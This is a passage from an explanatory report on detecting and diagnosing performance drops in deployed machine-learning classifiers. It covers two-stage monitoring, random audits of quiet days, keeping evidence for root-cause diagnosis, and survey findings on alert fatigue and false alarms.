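| STAGGER (concept shift) | 60.4% | 86.2% |
| Covariate shift | 89.4% | 89.6% |

On SEA and STAGGER, a policy that retrained only after a diagnosis of concept shift did about as well as always retraining. It used no labels on the covariate shift, where retraining gained only 0.2 points. Diagnosing a covariate shift as a concept shift wastes 2,000 labels, but the opposite mistake is much worse on STAGGER, where it would give up almost 26 points of accuracy. An operator who is unsure of the diagnosis should lean toward retraining in a case like this, unless a pipeline fault could be the cause.

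### Drops that the monitor misses

The second stage never sees a drop that the monitor misses. This matters less if the drop lasts and each day's check is an independent chance to detect it. With 80% power in the first stage and 90% in the second, the chance of confirming a drop within three days is

$$1-0.28^3\approx98\%.$$

Repeated checks help much less if the monitor can't detect the cause of the drop. After a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, the monitor raises an alarm on only 5% of days, the same rate as before the shift. When it does, the label test has a 90% chance of confirming the drop, so the system has a 4.5% chance of finding the drop each day and takes 22 days on average. In the case above, that delay results in 22,000 errors.

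Random audits shorten this delay. The operator runs the second stage on a random share $q$ of the checks that raise no alarm, so the average cost per check becomes

$$c_1+\bigl(a+(1-a)\,q\bigr)c_2.$$

| Share of quiet days audited | Average days to find the concept shift | Extra labels over 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 0 |
| 2% | 16 | 6,800 |
| 10% | 8 | 33,900 |

Audits do little for drops that last only a day. The monitor misses two drops in 1,000 days, and auditing 2% of quiet days would have only about a 4% chance of finding at least one of them. Audits are mainly useful against lasting problems, but they also help estimate how often the monitor misses drops, which can't be learned from alarms alone. The audited days have to be chosen at random, because auditing only days that look suspicious would tend to miss the same drops as the monitor.

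The same idea can apply to individual inputs. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) divides a fixed number of labels at each step between regions where the model has recently made large errors and regions it has not checked for a while. With 100 labels and an exploration share of 20%, 80 go to the high-error regions and 20 to the regions not recently checked. Diagnosis starts only if the errors exceed a control limit. Otherwise, the new labels join the historical data.

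### Lost evidence and late diagnosis

By the time of an alarm, the evidence needed to explain it may be gone. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies of monitoring with information from outside the model, give an example from a shop's churn classifier. Page visits from younger users suddenly fall, and an alarm goes off. There are three possible explanations:

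- A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, which is harmless.
- A competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, so the classifier needs retraining.
- A change in the data format, together with outdated features, has corrupted the inputs, so the pipeline needs repair.

The recorded inputs may not show the cause, as with the streaming service's failed join. To find it, an engineer needs error logs, the times features were last updated, and the dates of campaigns and sales. If the system starts recording these only after the alarm, the engineer has nothing from before the change to compare them with.

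An operator who runs the diagnosis only after an alarm needs to store each batch's inputs, predictions, model version and pipeline records for longer than the detection delay. At 10,000 predictions a day, 90 days of records take up 1.8 gigabytes if each record is 2 kilobytes. If the inputs are 2-megabyte images, they take up 1.8 terabytes, so the operator may have to keep only a random sample. Privacy rules can also limit what the operator keeps and for how long.

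Running the second stage only after an alarm delays diagnosis even when all the evidence is available, and late labels lengthen the delay. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* includes a gate that, by default, waits until 70% of the window has labels. If labels take 30 days and the window covers 10 days, the gate can't open until about 37 days after the window starts. In the meantime, an operator can begin a diagnosis from stored inputs and pipeline logs, or send doubtful cases to people.

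A benign shift can raise the alarm rate enough to remove most of the savings, as happened with Cao's input trigger in Washington, DC. In this example, a benign shift that set off the monitor every day for 60 days would use 21,600 labels, more than the system would otherwise use in 1,000 days. A cap of one confirmation a week would reduce this to about 3,200, but if a real drop began during the benign shift, its first label test might not come for up to a week. Resetting the monitor's reference, as Cao's variant does, would restore the savings sooner but weaken the guarantees.

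### What is known from practice

Practitioners consistently describe alert fatigue and slow investigations, but few studies have measured either for deployed classifiers. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Seventy percent had encountered problems with a system in use, most often with the model's performance. Respondents reported that monitoring added work, strained storage and caused alert fatigue, and that alert thresholds were hard to set. They also wanted tools that recommend fixes. The researchers recruited respondents mainly through direct messages and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

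*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* gives a similar account, based on interviews and case studies. Engineers often set rules from their own judgment, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, and record the reasons only in chat messages or personal notes. After an alarm, they have to reconstruct by hand what the system was doing. This suggests that staff spend much of a diagnosis finding information, and that better records would reduce that time.

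In the November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, the most common difficulty was finding the root cause across parts of a system, which 31 of the 94 sources reported. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came next, with 30. Fifteen sources reported problems with alert quality or thresholds. Only two monitored concept shift. Automated responses mostly blocked unacceptable output or retrained the model, and they usually followed preset rules instead of an established cause.

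Figures on false alarms are easier to find in neighboring fields such as patient monitoring. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that often more than 70% of alerts from devices that track vital signs require no action. High alarm volumes led staff to override more alarms and respond more slowly. If engineers react in the same way, the 80% power in the 1,000-day example is too optimistic, because they will ignore some correct alarms.

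The best evidence that filtering works in daily use comes from cloud computing. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a filter that ran for over a year at an unnamed company and cut one gaming platform's alerts from about 300,000 a day to 15,000. That is still about 10 a minute, so another stage decides whether each minute's alerts need an engineer. These decisions were 98% accurate, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often an engineer was needed. If only 1% of minutes required one, a system that never called an engineer would be 99% accurate. The reduction in alerts also doesn't show how many alerts about real problems the filter removed.

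In healthcare, running the second stage only after an alarm is mainly a proposal. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. It proposes testing first for a shift in the data, then for a loss of performance larger than a set tolerance, and finally identifying the patient groups affected.

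Running the second stage only after an alarm saves less than it appears to. The proposed tests for label shift and concept shift need labels from production, and an operator who has those labels can measure accuracy directly. Testing only the inputs first would save labels but miss a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of labels is an open problem at every stage, and that operators have to trade off false alarms, delay, the number of labels and how finely they examine subgroups.

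Random audits are also only a recommendation so far. Naveed and colleagues advise operators to check a sample of cases that raised no alarm, along with those that did, and to compare both with labels that arrive later or with expert judgment. They suggest automated responses should start as recommendations to engineers, then run with human approval, and run alone only once they have proved correct. They also call for studies to report alarm precision, time to diagnosis and human effort. An operator can start by recording, for every alarm, whether it was real, how long the investigation took and how many labels it used. With these records and the audits, the operator could replace the assumed rates in the 1,000-day example with measured ones.
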